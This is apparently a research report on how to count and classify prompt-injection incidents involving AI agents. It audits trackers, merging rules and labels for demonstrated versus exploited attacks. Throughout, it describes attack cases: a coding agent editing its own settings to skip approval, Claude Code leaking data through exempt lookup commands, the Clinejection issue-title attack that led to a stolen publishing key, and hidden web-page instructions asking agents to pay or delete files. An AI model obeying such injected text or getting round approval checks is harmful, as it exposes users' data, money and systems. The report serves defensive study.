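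The 29 posts aren't 29 prompt injections either. One describes an ordinary programming error in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, a program that gives an AI agent access to files. The last describes AgentHopper, a research project on a virus that spreads between coding agents. Other sources count the same month very differently:

| Source | How the month appears |
|---|---|
| Embrace The Red | 29 posts |
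| Willison's digest of August 15 | 15 one-sentence summaries |
| Brodt and colleagues | Five of their 36 entries |
| A community wiki | One incident |

The wiki page, *Month of AI Bugs (August 2025)*, also claims that the series covered "every frontier model and every major agentic development kit", which is far more than 15 products. Brodt and colleagues date AgentHopper to December 2025, when Rehberger presented it at a conference, but he had already published it in August. A compiler can catch both errors by checking the blog.

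Willison's posts are most useful as an index to other people's findings. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, links to each of Rehberger's first 15 posts and gives a CVE number for the Cursor flaw, which Rehberger's list of titles omits. He also looks for patterns, noting that an alarming number of the flaws remained unfixed after 90 or 120 days, mostly, he thinks, because a fix would have made the tool much less useful. His digest shouldn't count as a second source for a flaw, since its information comes from Rehberger.

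Security companies tend to test the software their customers use. Among the 36 cases, Aim Security reported flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Cursor, Noma Security in Salesforce's and Google's business assistants, and PromptArmor in Slack, Notion and Claude Cowork. Many of these companies also sell protection. Wang and colleagues cite an AppOmni post whose title promotes the company's own product, "Stop Prompt Injection Attacks in ServiceNow with AppOmni AgentGuard". The finding may be sound, but the software maker's own notice is a better source for how many customers were exposed.

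### What a post adds to a catalog entry

A good post explains what the user had to do for the attack to work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before running most commands, but Rehberger found that a few were exempt, including some that look up internet addresses. Injected instructions could therefore make the agent look up an address containing stolen data without asking the user, and the attacker's server would log the request.

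His attack on GitHub Copilot got around approval in another way, by making the agent edit its own settings file so that it no longer needed approval. A catalog entry that says only "data exfiltration" or "remote code execution" would give a tester none of these details. A dataset would be more useful with separate fields for how the hostile text arrived, whether the user had to approve an action, and how the data got out.

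A post may also have a timeline. Brodt and colleagues date ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, to July 2025, but the Noma post they cite is from September. The earlier date may be when Noma found or reported the flaw. A dataset needs separate columns for when the researcher reported a flaw, when the vendor fixed it and when the public learned of it, with unknown dates left blank.

The vendor's reply is often available only in the researcher's blog post. According to Willison, each of Rehberger's August posts has notes on how he disclosed the flaw. Someone compiling a catalog can use such notes to separate flaws that a vendor fixed from those it rejected or ignored, though the notes give the researcher's side of the exchange. A fix may not last. According to Wiz's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Rehberger, he argues that vendors repeatedly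 reintroduce these flaws. A catalog entry marked "fixed" should therefore include a version number and a date.

### Academic compilations

Academic compilations apply one scheme to many posts, which makes the cases easier to compare. Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and divide an attack into seven possible stages:

1. Initial access: the hostile text reaches the model.
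2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt finds out what the system can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive beyond one exchange.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions later.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. Actions on objective: the attack does what it was for, such as stealing data.

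Rehberger uses the similar name "AI Kill Chain" for a different concept, in which an injection tricks an agent into misusing its permissions through a tool that runs automatically.

The promptware paper says in its abstract that at least 21 attacks pass through four or more stages, but in its introduction it says at least 15. Its table lists 22, with 13 attacks at four stages and nine at five. The figure of 15 matches the number of these attacks from 2025 and January 2026 alone.

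The total also depends on what counts as persistence. Brodt and colleagues include hostile text that waits in an email or document until an assistant retrieves it. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack for this reason, although it needs only one email. If this weaker form of persistence were excluded, five attacks would drop below four stages and 17 would remain. The coding isn't entirely consistent, since a hostile document shared through Google counts as persistent but one uploaded to Notion does not.

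Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become more complex. None of their three cases from 2023 had four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 since. But they chose prominent cases, and nearly all were demonstrations by researchers, who had more to demonstrate as assistants gained memory and tools over these years. The trend is therefore good evidence of which attacks have become possible, but not of what criminals do.

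The number of stages in an attack doesn't measure its damage. In the Freysa case, someone used an attack with only three stages to get an AI agent to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa is an awkward example of theft, though, because it was a public contest whose organizers invited people to try.

Other academic collections use different units. Khodayari and colleagues, whose web survey was used earlier to help estimate frequency, published about 15,300 injection strings (pieces of text) from live websites, and one site can contribute several. They removed identifying details from the public version to avoid exposing site owners, so a compiler can use it to study wording but can't easily match a string to an incident. Qualified researchers can apply for the full data.

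### Company trackers

Several companies maintain lists of AI incidents, and their standards vary widely. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* shows 100 entries reported between January 28 and September 30, 2026. That number may be the page's display limit. The list includes laboratory demonstrations, CVEs, data breaches and accidents with no attacker, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's production database. The page gives no rule for inclusion.

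Fifteen of the 100 entries use the phrase "prompt injection" or a close variant. Fourteen of these describe flaws or demonstrations. The other concerns Hades, a set of malicious software packages containing text meant to mislead AI malware scanners. Hades resembles the Skynet malware in ATLAS, but its packages were part of an actual campaign. The entry doesn't establish that any scanner was misled, so "attempted" is the strongest label it supports.

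A phrase search works especially poorly for August, when none of the eight entries contains the phrase but seven describe hostile links, web pages, logs or other content that manipulated an AI system. A chart based on the phrase would show no prompt injection that month because the writer used other words.

PointGuard's severity scores don't separate real harm from possible harm. Two flaws in Cursor that could turn a prompt injection into control of a developer's computer scored 8.2, while the Instagram takeovers through Meta's support chatbot, which affected up to 20,225 accounts, scored 7.7. The scores also differ from the CVSS scores in vulnerability registers, so the two shouldn't go in the same column. For example, PointGuard gives 6 to a Microsoft flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10.

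The Agent Incident Registry is also a company tracker, but it is much stricter, with the source checks and separate record of real harm described earlier. Enkrypt AI warns on the registry's website, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". Most of these sites would benefit from the same warning. The main obstacle to using the registry is legal. As of September 4, 2026, Enkrypt reserved all rights and asked people to contact it before reusing the data, though it promised an open license with a forthcoming paper.

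Oso's *Introducing Agents Gone Rogue* describes a register with a category for "tricked agents", meaning prompt injection. The category makes the register easy to search, but Oso says the register covers defenses as well as failures and exploits, so an entry may not describe an attack. Oso's head of marketing wrote the announcement, which ends by offering the company's help with running agents safely.

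Percentages from company collections need particular care. Adversa AI, which sells AI security, says that simple prompts caused 35% of all real-world AI security incidents, but that figure is a share of the cases Adversa gathered and doesn't apply to AI incidents in general. Adversa also names Amazon Q among the systems that failed, although AWS says the malicious prompt never ran. OWASP's analysis ranked prompt injection twelfth of twenty risks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Adversa's figure, because the collections differ and "simple prompts" is not an established category.

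### Auditing genai-incidents

The largest tracker of this kind is *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, usually known by its package name, genai-incidents. A GitHub user, emmanuelgjr, assembles this open dataset largely with software, combining most of the catalogs described so far with researcher blogs, vendor threat reports and academic papers. Version 2.0.0 was released on May 17, according to PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software.

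A forum post announcing *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* gave a total of 7,725 entries in June 2026. OWASP gathered almost as many records (7,714) for its 2026 list but drew on far fewer sources, so the similar totals don't mean the two collections are the same.

The post calls the 7,725 entries "real-world & research incidents". An entry qualifies on any one of four grounds:

- real-world exploitation, breach or misuse involving generative AI or agents
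- a publicly disclosed vulnerability in AI software
- an attack that researchers demonstrated, with a credible proof of concept and a public write-up
- a finding by a security researcher with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it

Only the first ground for inclusion requires that something happened outside a test. The second allows ordinary software bugs, and the maintainer's scripts find AI-related CVEs by searching for 56 keywords. Every entry needs at least one working link, which helps readers check it, but the entry may still describe a vulnerability rather than an incident.

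Some entries don't even describe a particular flaw. The dataset includes one entry for each probe in garak, the scanner mentioned in connection with AVID, and one for each attack plugin or strategy in promptfoo, another testing tool. A probe is a type of test, so it has no victim or attack date and doesn't show that any product failed. If garak's developers added 20 probes, the dataset could list 20 more incidents even if no new attacks had occurred.

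Category, one of two fields that help to sort the entries, has six values: real-world, research, red-team, vulnerability-disclosure, threat-report and policy. The last is odd, since a policy document doesn't obviously meet any of the four grounds. Each entry appears to have only one category, even when a case fits several. EchoLeak, for example, could be research, red-team or vulnerability-disclosure. A flaw that criminals exploited after its disclosure could stay under vulnerability-disclosure, so a search for real-world cases would miss it.

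The other field is the quality tier, which is curated, reviewed or auto. The forum post says only that the tier shows the level of vetting, but "auto" presumably means no person checked the entry. Even a curated entry may describe a demonstration, because the tier is separate from the category.

There are also two ways to search for prompt injections. The example in the package documentation uses the attack vector "prompt-injection", while the one in the forum post uses OWASP's code LLM01. An entry has one attack vector but can have several OWASP codes, so if the maintainer's software classed EchoLeak's vector as data exfiltration, only the second search could find it. It is safer to run both and combine the results.

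Each further filter changes what the count means:

| Filter | What the count represents |
|---|---|
| None | Linked entries on AI security, including types of test |
| Attack vector "prompt-injection" or code LLM01 | Entries that a person or program associated with prompt injection |
| As above, without garak and promptfoo entries | Mostly published flaws, demonstrations and attacks |
| As above, category "real-world" only | Entries classed as real events, whether or not the injection worked |
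| As above, tier "curated" or "reviewed" only | Those real-world entries that a person has apparently checked |

The number in the second row includes tests and unexploited flaws, so reporting it as a count of attacks would overstate them. The number in the last row is much closer to a count of attacks, but it still doesn't separate attempts from successes, and it leaves out attacks that nobody has reviewed. Anyone compiling incidents still has to read the linked sources.

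Automated collection can also lose the details needed to recognize a case. The maintainer's script for the AI Incident Database reads the short summaries that web pages provide for link previews. Software that relies on them could easily miss a case like the Bankrbot theft, because only an attached report describes it as a prompt injection.

The *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* website has a chart of the "most-targeted" vendors and products. "Most often listed" would be more accurate, because the data includes CVEs and demonstrations.

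The dataset's entries keep stable numbers and show when the maintainer added and last changed them. When entries are merged, a separate file redirects readers from the numbers that disappeared. The scripts are public, so outsiders can see how the collection was built and how duplicates are removed. The dataset is a very good source of leads, but its total is not a count of attacks.

### A checklist for judging a tracker

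Five questions are usually enough to decide how far to trust a tracker:

1. **Is there a written rule for inclusion?** Test it on EchoLeak, a CVE with no known attack, and a scanner probe. If the rule doesn't settle whether each belongs, the total has no clear meaning.
2. **Does each entry link to the original account?** A link to a news story or another tracker is only a lead. Enkrypt marks records that rest on secondary evidence alone as medium confidence, which is a sensible practice to copy.
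3. **Can you cite a dated version?** If the tracker is only a web page that changes, save a copy. For genai-incidents, count the entries in the downloaded file, because the website says only "7,000+".
4. **What happens to mistakes?** Look for a changelog, a way to submit corrections, and record numbers that still lead somewhere after a merge or a change of name.
5. **What does the compiler sell?**

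## Merging records that describe the same flaw or event

Anyone who combines several of these sources will get duplicates, because a well-known flaw can appear in almost all of them. Before removing any duplicates, they have to decide whether each row of the dataset represents a technique, a flaw, an affected product or an event, meaning an attack on particular victims.

### Choosing what to count

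In ATLAS case study CS0052, MITRE describes researchers who found 20 flaws in 11 toolkits for building AI applications. Each flaw could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, and the researchers showed that prompt injection was a way to exploit them. ATLAS has one record for all of this, but other datasets could have anywhere from none to 20:

| What a row represents | Rows for this finding |
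|---|---|
| Technique | 1 |
| Flaw | 20 |
| Affected toolkit | 11 |
| Hostile event | 0 |

The number of flaws in a single record can be debatable. In CS0036, researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot desktop applications. An attacker with a token could inject prompts into the victim's conversations. This could count as three flaws, one per application, or as a single shared flaw, which is suggested by OpenAI's reply that it was up to Microsoft to fix the behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft said the attack didn't qualify for a CVE, so a dataset built from CVEs would probably leave it out.

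Counting techniques instead of flaws makes totals much smaller. In 2023, the blog Embrace the Red showed that ChatGPT and Google Bard could each leak a conversation by displaying an image whose web address contained the stolen text. EchoLeak used the same trick in 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". Those products count as at least a dozen flaws, even though the technique is the same, because each vendor had to fix its own product.

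Records in a single catalog can also differ in scope. AVID's *Database* lists one 2026 report that covers a prompt injection against several models. It also lists 51 reports, numbered 125 to 175, that each cover one automated test of a single model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.

For most purposes, it is best for each merged record to describe one flaw in one product, because such a flaw has one vendor, usually one fix and sometimes a CVE. Events belong in a second table that links to the flaws involved, since a flaw may have many known attacks or none. Incidents from the AI Incident Database fit the second table because each covers one bounded event.

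### EchoLeak across the catalogs

The EchoLeak flaw is a good test of a merging method because its records have little in common. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May and public disclosure to June 11.

The table below compares eight sources. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's advisory, and GCVE (2025) reproduces the CVE record alongside NVD's data. The zero-click exploit is also the last of the 14 cases in OWASP's (2025) round-up. The AI Incident Database doesn't include it as an incident, and the database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page lists only Incident 1218, the audit-log flaw.

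| Source | Identifier | Date | Title | CVSS score assigned | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim Labs' post | The name EchoLeak | June 11, 2025 | Breaking down 'EchoLeak'... | None | Fix released |
| Microsoft's advisory | CVE-2025-32711 | June 11, 2025 | M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability | 9.3, critical | Fixed, no customer action needed |
| NVD | CVE-2025-32711 | June 11, 2025 | None | 7.5, high | "Modified" |
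| ATLAS | AML.CS0059, with the CVE | May 2025 | EchoLeak: Zero-Click Prompt Injection Targeting M365 Copilot for Data Exfiltration | None | Exercise, fixed, no known hostile use |
| OWASP round-up | Exploit 14, no CVE | June 2025 | M365 Copilot Zero-Click AI Command Injection | None | Fixed |
| AI Incident Database | Reports 5307 and 5329, no incident | 2025 | Two news headlines | None | No known victims |
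| AVID | None among the first 175 reports of 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| GCVE, a vulnerability tracker | GCVE-0-2025-32711 | June 11, 2025 | Same as Microsoft's | None, but shows both scores above | CISA: exploitation "none" |

Searches for "prompt injection" or CWE-1427 miss the official record because its description says "Ai command injection" and Microsoft gave it the general weakness class CWE-74. A search for LLM01 would also miss OWASP's entry, because OWASP tagged it LLM02 and LLM09.

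The dates also conflict. ATLAS's May date matches the fix but neither the discovery nor the disclosure. OWASP says Microsoft fixed the flaw in its regular June updates, whereas BleepingComputer, like Reddy and Gujral, dates the fix to May.

The status column mixes different kinds of information. NVD's "Modified" means only that someone changed the record. CISA's assessment from June 14, 2025 may be out of date, since Tenable's *CVE 2025 32711* now links to several GitHub projects about the flaw, one with "Exploit" in its name.

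### Four matching rules and their errors

The software behind *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, or genai-incidents, compares records using four rules and merges them at the first match:

1. They share a CVE.
2. They share an identifier from a source catalog, such as an AI Incident Database number.
3. They link to the same web page, after the software standardizes the addresses.
4. They have similar titles and their years differ by at most one.

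Two records are merged if any of the four rules matches them, so a single faulty match is enough to merge records of different flaws. Adding rules therefore reduces missed merges but increases false ones.

A shared CVE is the most reliable evidence that two records describe the same flaw, but software can collect the number from the wrong place. Tenable's page for EchoLeak links to a June 2026 article about another Copilot flaw, probably SearchLeak, which has its own number, CVE-2026-42824, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). A program that assigned the Tenable page's CVE to the article would merge the two flaws. In a dataset of events, matching by CVE would also merge two criminals' attacks on different victims through one flaw. Matching by CVE also misses OWASP's EchoLeak entry, which has no CVE.

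Shared catalog identifiers cause false merges when one source document covers several flaws. If a compiler wrote a separate entry for each attack in the Hacker News article described earlier, but gave every entry the article's AI Incident Database report number, the software would merge them again.

The same rule could fail to merge records of the audit-log flaw, which OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) also describes. genai-incidents uses an official file to match OECD records with AI Incident Database numbers. If the file omitted this pair, the records would share no identifier, because Microsoft reportedly chose not to assign a CVE.

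Matching records by shared links can produce false matches when the records cite general background pages. ATLAS's CS0048, about exposed control panels for the OpenClaw assistant, lists OpenClaw's GitHub page as a reference, so it would match a record of any unrelated OpenClaw flaw that cites the same page. The link rule can also miss a match when the same document has two addresses. The CVE record links to EchoLeak's original disclosure on Aim Security's website, while ATLAS links to a copy on Cato Networks' site. The paper by Reddy and Gujral is also on both a preprint server and a publisher's site.

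Titles are the weakest evidence that two records describe the same flaw. A simple similarity score divides the number of words two titles share by the number of distinct words across both. The next table gives this score for four pairs. In one pair, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) has a title much like SearchLeak's. The security company Varonis found both flaws, and both attacks used a crafted link, but Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June and fixed the other in August.

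| Pair of records | Same flaw? | Shared words | Different words in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS on ChatGPT and on Google Bard | No | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| OECD on SearchLeak and on the August flaw | No | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Microsoft and OWASP on EchoLeak | Yes | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |
| AI Incident Database and OECD on the audit-log flaw | Yes | 3 | 18 | 0.17 |

Both false pairs score higher than both true ones, so any cutoff low enough to merge the true pairs would also merge the false ones. genai-incidents may use a better measure, but matching is still difficult because a single catalog tends to use similar titles for different flaws, while different catalogs describe the same flaw in different words.

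### How errors form chains

After each merge, genai-incidents updates its index so that the combined record can match others through any of its identifiers or links. This catches duplicates that share no identifier or link but each match a third record, though it also means one wrong merge can lead to more.

Suppose a compiler makes one entry for each of the 14 cases in OWASP's second-quarter 2025 round-up, and each entry links to the round-up. The EchoLeak entry also has a CVE, so it merges with NVD's record. The link rule then merges it with the other 13 entries, because they cite the same page. One of those entries covers an NVIDIA software flaw that has its own CVE, so NVD's record of that flaw joins the group too. The result is one record that combines EchoLeak, DeepSeek's open database, deepfake songs and an NVIDIA bug. The published rules have no exception for pages that cover several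 cases.

Long chains are unreliable even without such a page. If each match has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the matches in a chain of five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Two precautions prevent most of this damage. The compiler can exclude round-ups, product home pages and other general pages from the link rule. The software can also set aside any group of more than, say, ten records until a person has checked it.

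### What merging does to severity, dates and categories

Even a correct merge can distort the data. When severities differ, genai-incidents keeps the highest. For EchoLeak, it keeps Microsoft's rating of critical instead of NVD's rating of high. Both scorers agree that an attacker needs no account and no action by the user. Microsoft scores the flaw higher because it also counts some effect on data integrity and an impact beyond the flawed component. Keeping only the higher score hides this difference of judgment.

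Taking the maximum also makes widely covered flaws look worse. Suppose that scorers are right on average, but that each one's error is equally likely to fall anywhere from one point too low to one point too high. The highest of *n* scores will then be too high by an average of

(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1) points.

The bias is zero with one score, a third of a point with two, and two-thirds of a point with five. A famous flaw would outrank an equally serious obscure one simply because more people had scored it.

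When records give different dates, genai-incidents uses the more precise one. This can put the date of disclosure in the field for the date of the event, because vendors publish on a known day, while outsiders often know only the month in which something was found or fixed. For EchoLeak, the rule would choose June 11 from the CVE record over May from ATLAS, and the flaw would appear to have been discovered after Microsoft fixed it. The dataset has a separate field for disclosure dates, but it helps only if someone has filled it in correctly.

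genai-incidents combines category codes instead of choosing between them. Reddy and Gujral assign EchoLeak five codes from OWASP's 2023 list, including LLM08 for excessive agency. In the 2025 list, which genai-incidents uses, LLM08 means vector and embedding weaknesses. Unless someone translates the codes first, the merged record will have a category that nobody meant to give it.

Merging lists of affected products requires similar care. Red Hat, which sells business software, also publishes a record for EchoLeak's CVE, but only to say that a product is not affected. Software that collects every product named under a CVE could wrongly list that product as vulnerable.

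### A merging procedure that can be undone

These problems are manageable if the compiler never overwrites a source record. A workable procedure is:

1. Save every source record unchanged, with its identifier, catalog version and download date. This also preserves the overlap between catalogs, which is useful for estimating how many cases are missing.
2. Create a canonical record, the dataset's own entry, for each flaw, and link the source records to it. Do the same for events in a separate table.
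3. Merge automatically only when both records give the same CVE as their main subject. Send every other match to a person.
4. Log each merge with the two identifiers, the rule that matched, the date and the reviewer's name. Log rejected pairs too, so that nobody has to review them again.
5. Keep each source's severity, date and categories. If the canonical record needs a single value, choose it by a stated rule, such as "the vendor's score".
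6. Check a random sample of merges by hand, along with a sample of similar records left separate.

genai-incidents already does part of this. It keeps the records imported from each source in separate files, so the maintainer can correct a rule and rebuild the dataset.

For the last step, it makes sense to sample near matches among the unmerged pairs, such as records about the same product from the same year. The 7,725 entries that *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* had in June 2026 form nearly 30 million possible pairs, and almost all are obviously unrelated, so a random sample would be useless.

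Suppose that a compiler starts with 1,000 source records and makes 400 merges. Each merge reduces the count by one, leaving 600 flaws. The compiler checks 50 merges at random and finds three wrong, a rate of 6%, which suggests about 24 wrong merges in all. The compiler also has 300 near matches that stayed separate, checks 60, and finds that six are duplicates. That rate of 10% suggests about 30 missed merges. The corrected count is

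600 + 24 − 30 = 594.

Samples this small leave a lot of uncertainty. Three wrong merges in a sample of 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%, or 8 to 65 wrong merges in total. Six missed merges in a sample of 60 are consistent with 5% to 20%, or roughly 14 to 60 in total. The true number of flaws could therefore be as low as about 550 or as high as about 650. Even if a sample of 50 contained no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

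The estimate of missed merges is also probably too low, because it counts only near matches, which exclude duplicates that don't look alike. A catalog's compiler can test for these by running the software on known duplicates, such as the EchoLeak records in the table above, and counting how many canonical records it produces.

In this example, the two kinds of error almost cancel out in the total, but they may not in a ranking of products. Missed merges add rows for products whose flaws appear in many catalogs, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. False merges remove rows for products with several similar flaws, including Copilot. The compiler should therefore estimate both error rates for each product before comparing products.

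## Labelling each record as demonstrated, attempted or exploited

No catalog described so far reliably separates the prompt injections that researchers demonstrated from those that attackers exploited. Most have a field or rule that seems to do this but records something else, such as who acted. The Agent Incident Registry comes closest, but it tests for real harm, which is a stricter standard than exploitation.

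| Catalog | Closest field or rule | What it records | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Incident or exercise | In nearly all cases, whether the actor was a researcher | "Incident" includes attacks that failed |
| OWASP round-ups and agentic tracker | None | Demonstrations and attacks together | Readers have to sort the cases themselves |
| AI Incident Database | Its harm test | Whether an AI system contributed to harm or near harm | Omits most blocked attacks and has no field for whether the model obeyed |
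| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | Software's reading of news stories | Can treat a demonstration as realized harm |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incident or controversy | Whether an entry concerns an event or a public argument | Neither shows that anyone attacked |
| AVID | Report type | How much data supports a finding | Says nothing about hostile use |
| CVE records | CISA's exploitation signal | What CISA knew when it assessed the flaw | May be out of date |
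| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | Presence on the list | Reliable evidence of an attack | Failed attempts count |
| Agent Incident Registry | Consequence for a real party | Harm | Stricter than "exploited" |
| genai-incidents | Category "real-world" | The kind of entry | Doesn't separate attempts from successes |

### Five questions and a decision order

Labels are easier to assign consistently after answering five narrower questions. Any of the answers can be "unknown".

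| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | A researcher, a hostile party |
| Against whose system? | Their own or a copy, someone else's with permission, someone else's without permission |
| Did the model follow the instructions? | Yes in the attack itself, yes but only in tests, no |
| What harm do the sources document? | A short description with any amounts, or none |
| Who attests to it? | The victim or operator, a public log, the vendor, a researcher, the attacker, secondary sources only |

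The label then takes up to four steps:

1. **Did someone use a prompt injection?** If the record describes only a weakness, give it no label. If the sources don't settle whether the attack was an injection, label it "unknown".
2. **Did a hostile party use it against real targets?** If so, go to step 4. If the sources mention "attackers" but leave it unclear whether these were criminals or researchers, label it "unknown". Otherwise, go to step 3.
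3. **Did researchers make it work on a real product or a realistic copy?** If so, label it "demonstrated". If not, give it no label.
4. **Is there evidence that the model followed the instructions in the hostile attack?** If so, label it "exploited". If not, label it "attempted".

"Attempted" therefore covers both attacks that failed and attacks whose outcome nobody knows, and only the answer to the third question in the table distinguishes them. The label doesn't depend on harm or on who attests, though knowing who attests helps readers judge how far to trust it.

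The first step excludes some serious attacks. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* opens with the LiteLLM gateway, which had a backdoor for three hours in March 2026 while users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. The article traces this attack to a compromised automated build process and doesn't describe any injected instructions. The first step also excludes preparations, because a tool doesn't count as an attempt until someone uses it on a target. For example, Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for injecting AI agents.

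In the second step, "hostile" is hard to apply because motives are hard to prove. One workable rule is to judge conduct and call an actor hostile if they used the injection to take, change or spend something without the owner's consent. Under this rule, Jamieson O'Reilly counts as a researcher, because his poisoned add-on ran on 16 strangers' computers but he used the access only to warn them. The dataset should still show that he acted on other people's systems without permission.

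Labels belong in the table of events described earlier, because the same flaw can be demonstrated harmlessly in January and used in a theft in February. The flaw can then take the strongest label among its events.

### Two attacks in which a model obeyed

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the label "exploited" in at least two cases. In one, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, set up a Claude agent in December 2025 to sort new issues, the public bug reports on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the issue's title went directly into Claude's prompt. Claude also had permission to run commands.

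The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that an attacker could therefore use a title to make Claude install their software. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that this software could tamper with stored files that Cline reused when it built its nightly releases, and then steal the keys for publishing new versions. Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude followed it every time. He reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, got no answer despite several reminders, and published it on February 9, when the case was still a demonstration.

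However, someone else had already used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened the issue on January 28. Its title contained an injection copied from Khan's tests, which were publicly visible at the time. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly builds failed in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a tool Khan had published for this kind of tampering. On February 17, someone used a stolen key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed the OpenClaw assistant on users' computers.

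The evidence that Claude followed the instructions is strong but indirect. Neither Khan nor Bargury reproduces a log of Claude running the command on Cline's own project. Before the February 17 release, Khan wrote that the attacker's way in was unclear, though the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious path. The recovered title, the failed builds and the working key make another explanation unlikely. A labeler should record "yes, inferred" for whether the model followed the instructions.

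It is less certain that the actor was hostile. Bargury concludes that the account belonged to a bug hunter, partly because it had also targeted a test project that New Relic, a software company, had set up for bug hunters. The added program, OpenClaw, was also legitimate software. But Cline hadn't agreed to the test, and its users hadn't agreed to install OpenClaw, so the act counts as hostile under the conduct rule. A dataset that judged motive could label it a demonstration, which would leave one exploited case instead of two.

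Accounts of the harm also differ. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which may mean fewer machines, since one machine can download a program twice. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the release delivered no malicious code. According to The Hacker News, the release didn't affect Cline's extension for the VS Code editor. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists both Cline and its users as harmed, and states that the injection "reportedly" happened.

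The other exploited case is the theft through Grok and the Bankrbot trading system. The evidence is more direct, because Bankrbot announced the transfer in public and the blockchain recorded it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) quotes the system's developer on why the theft worked. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored replies from Grok, to prevent one AI from passing injected instructions to another, but the developers left this block out when they rewrote the software.

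The label depends on what Bankrbot did, since Grok only translated the Morse code message as the user asked. The attacker's original post is gone, so CryptoSlate could not check its exact wording. The developer said 80% of the funds had been returned, which reduces the loss but doesn't change the label.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Attempts are much easier to find than successes, because anyone can search public web pages for text addressed to AI systems. Google researchers searched for common injection phrases in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. They had Gemini judge the intent of each match and whether it looked out of place, then checked the results by hand. They didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. They did find a simple command to delete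 a reader's files, but thought it was unlikely to work.

Google doesn't give the counts behind the 32% rise in malicious injections it found between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 pages to 33, but almost certainly not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. It is also unclear whether the figure allows for differences in size between the Common Crawl snapshots. Common Crawl excludes most social media, so an attack like the one on Grok would not appear in these results.

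Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for injections in data from the company's own monitoring. Its main example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" on a page with 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The team knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad-checking system in actual use. It also describes twelve other cases:

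| Severity assigned by Unit 42 | Cases | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Deleting data, crashing a system or revealing company information |
| High | 5 | Payments, purchases or promotion of a phishing site |
| Medium | 2 | A favorable hiring decision or a glowing review of a spa |
| Low | 2 | Nonsense or endless repetition |

Unit 42's severity ratings describe what could happen if a model obeyed, because the team had little information about which attacks succeeded. They also don't reliably indicate hostile intent. A hidden instruction to delete a database gets the top rating, but a site owner may have written it as a joke or to annoy scrapers. The five high-severity cases, most of which were written to get money, are better candidates for "attempted". The two low-severity cases don't qualify as attempted, because Unit 42 defines that level as playful, protective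 or non-malicious.

"In the wild" in such reports usually means only that the text was on a live website. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* uses it this way for ten examples found by the security company Forcepoint. Several more things must happen before planted text compromises an agent:

1. An agent opens the page.
2. Its software passes the hidden text to the model.
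3. The model follows the instructions.
4. The agent has the tools and permissions to carry them out.
5. No spending limit, approval request or other safeguard stops it.

Someone who scans web pages sees none of these steps. Step 3 is enough for the label "exploited", but proving that it happened takes either evidence from the agent's side, such as a log, or a consequence that only an agent that followed the injected instructions could have caused.

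*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by Zscaler, another security company, shows how hard it is to find such a consequence. Zscaler found a website with fake documentation for a Python library, where hidden text told AI agents to buy a $3 license or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The attacker's wallet had received only larger payments, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had obeyed, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

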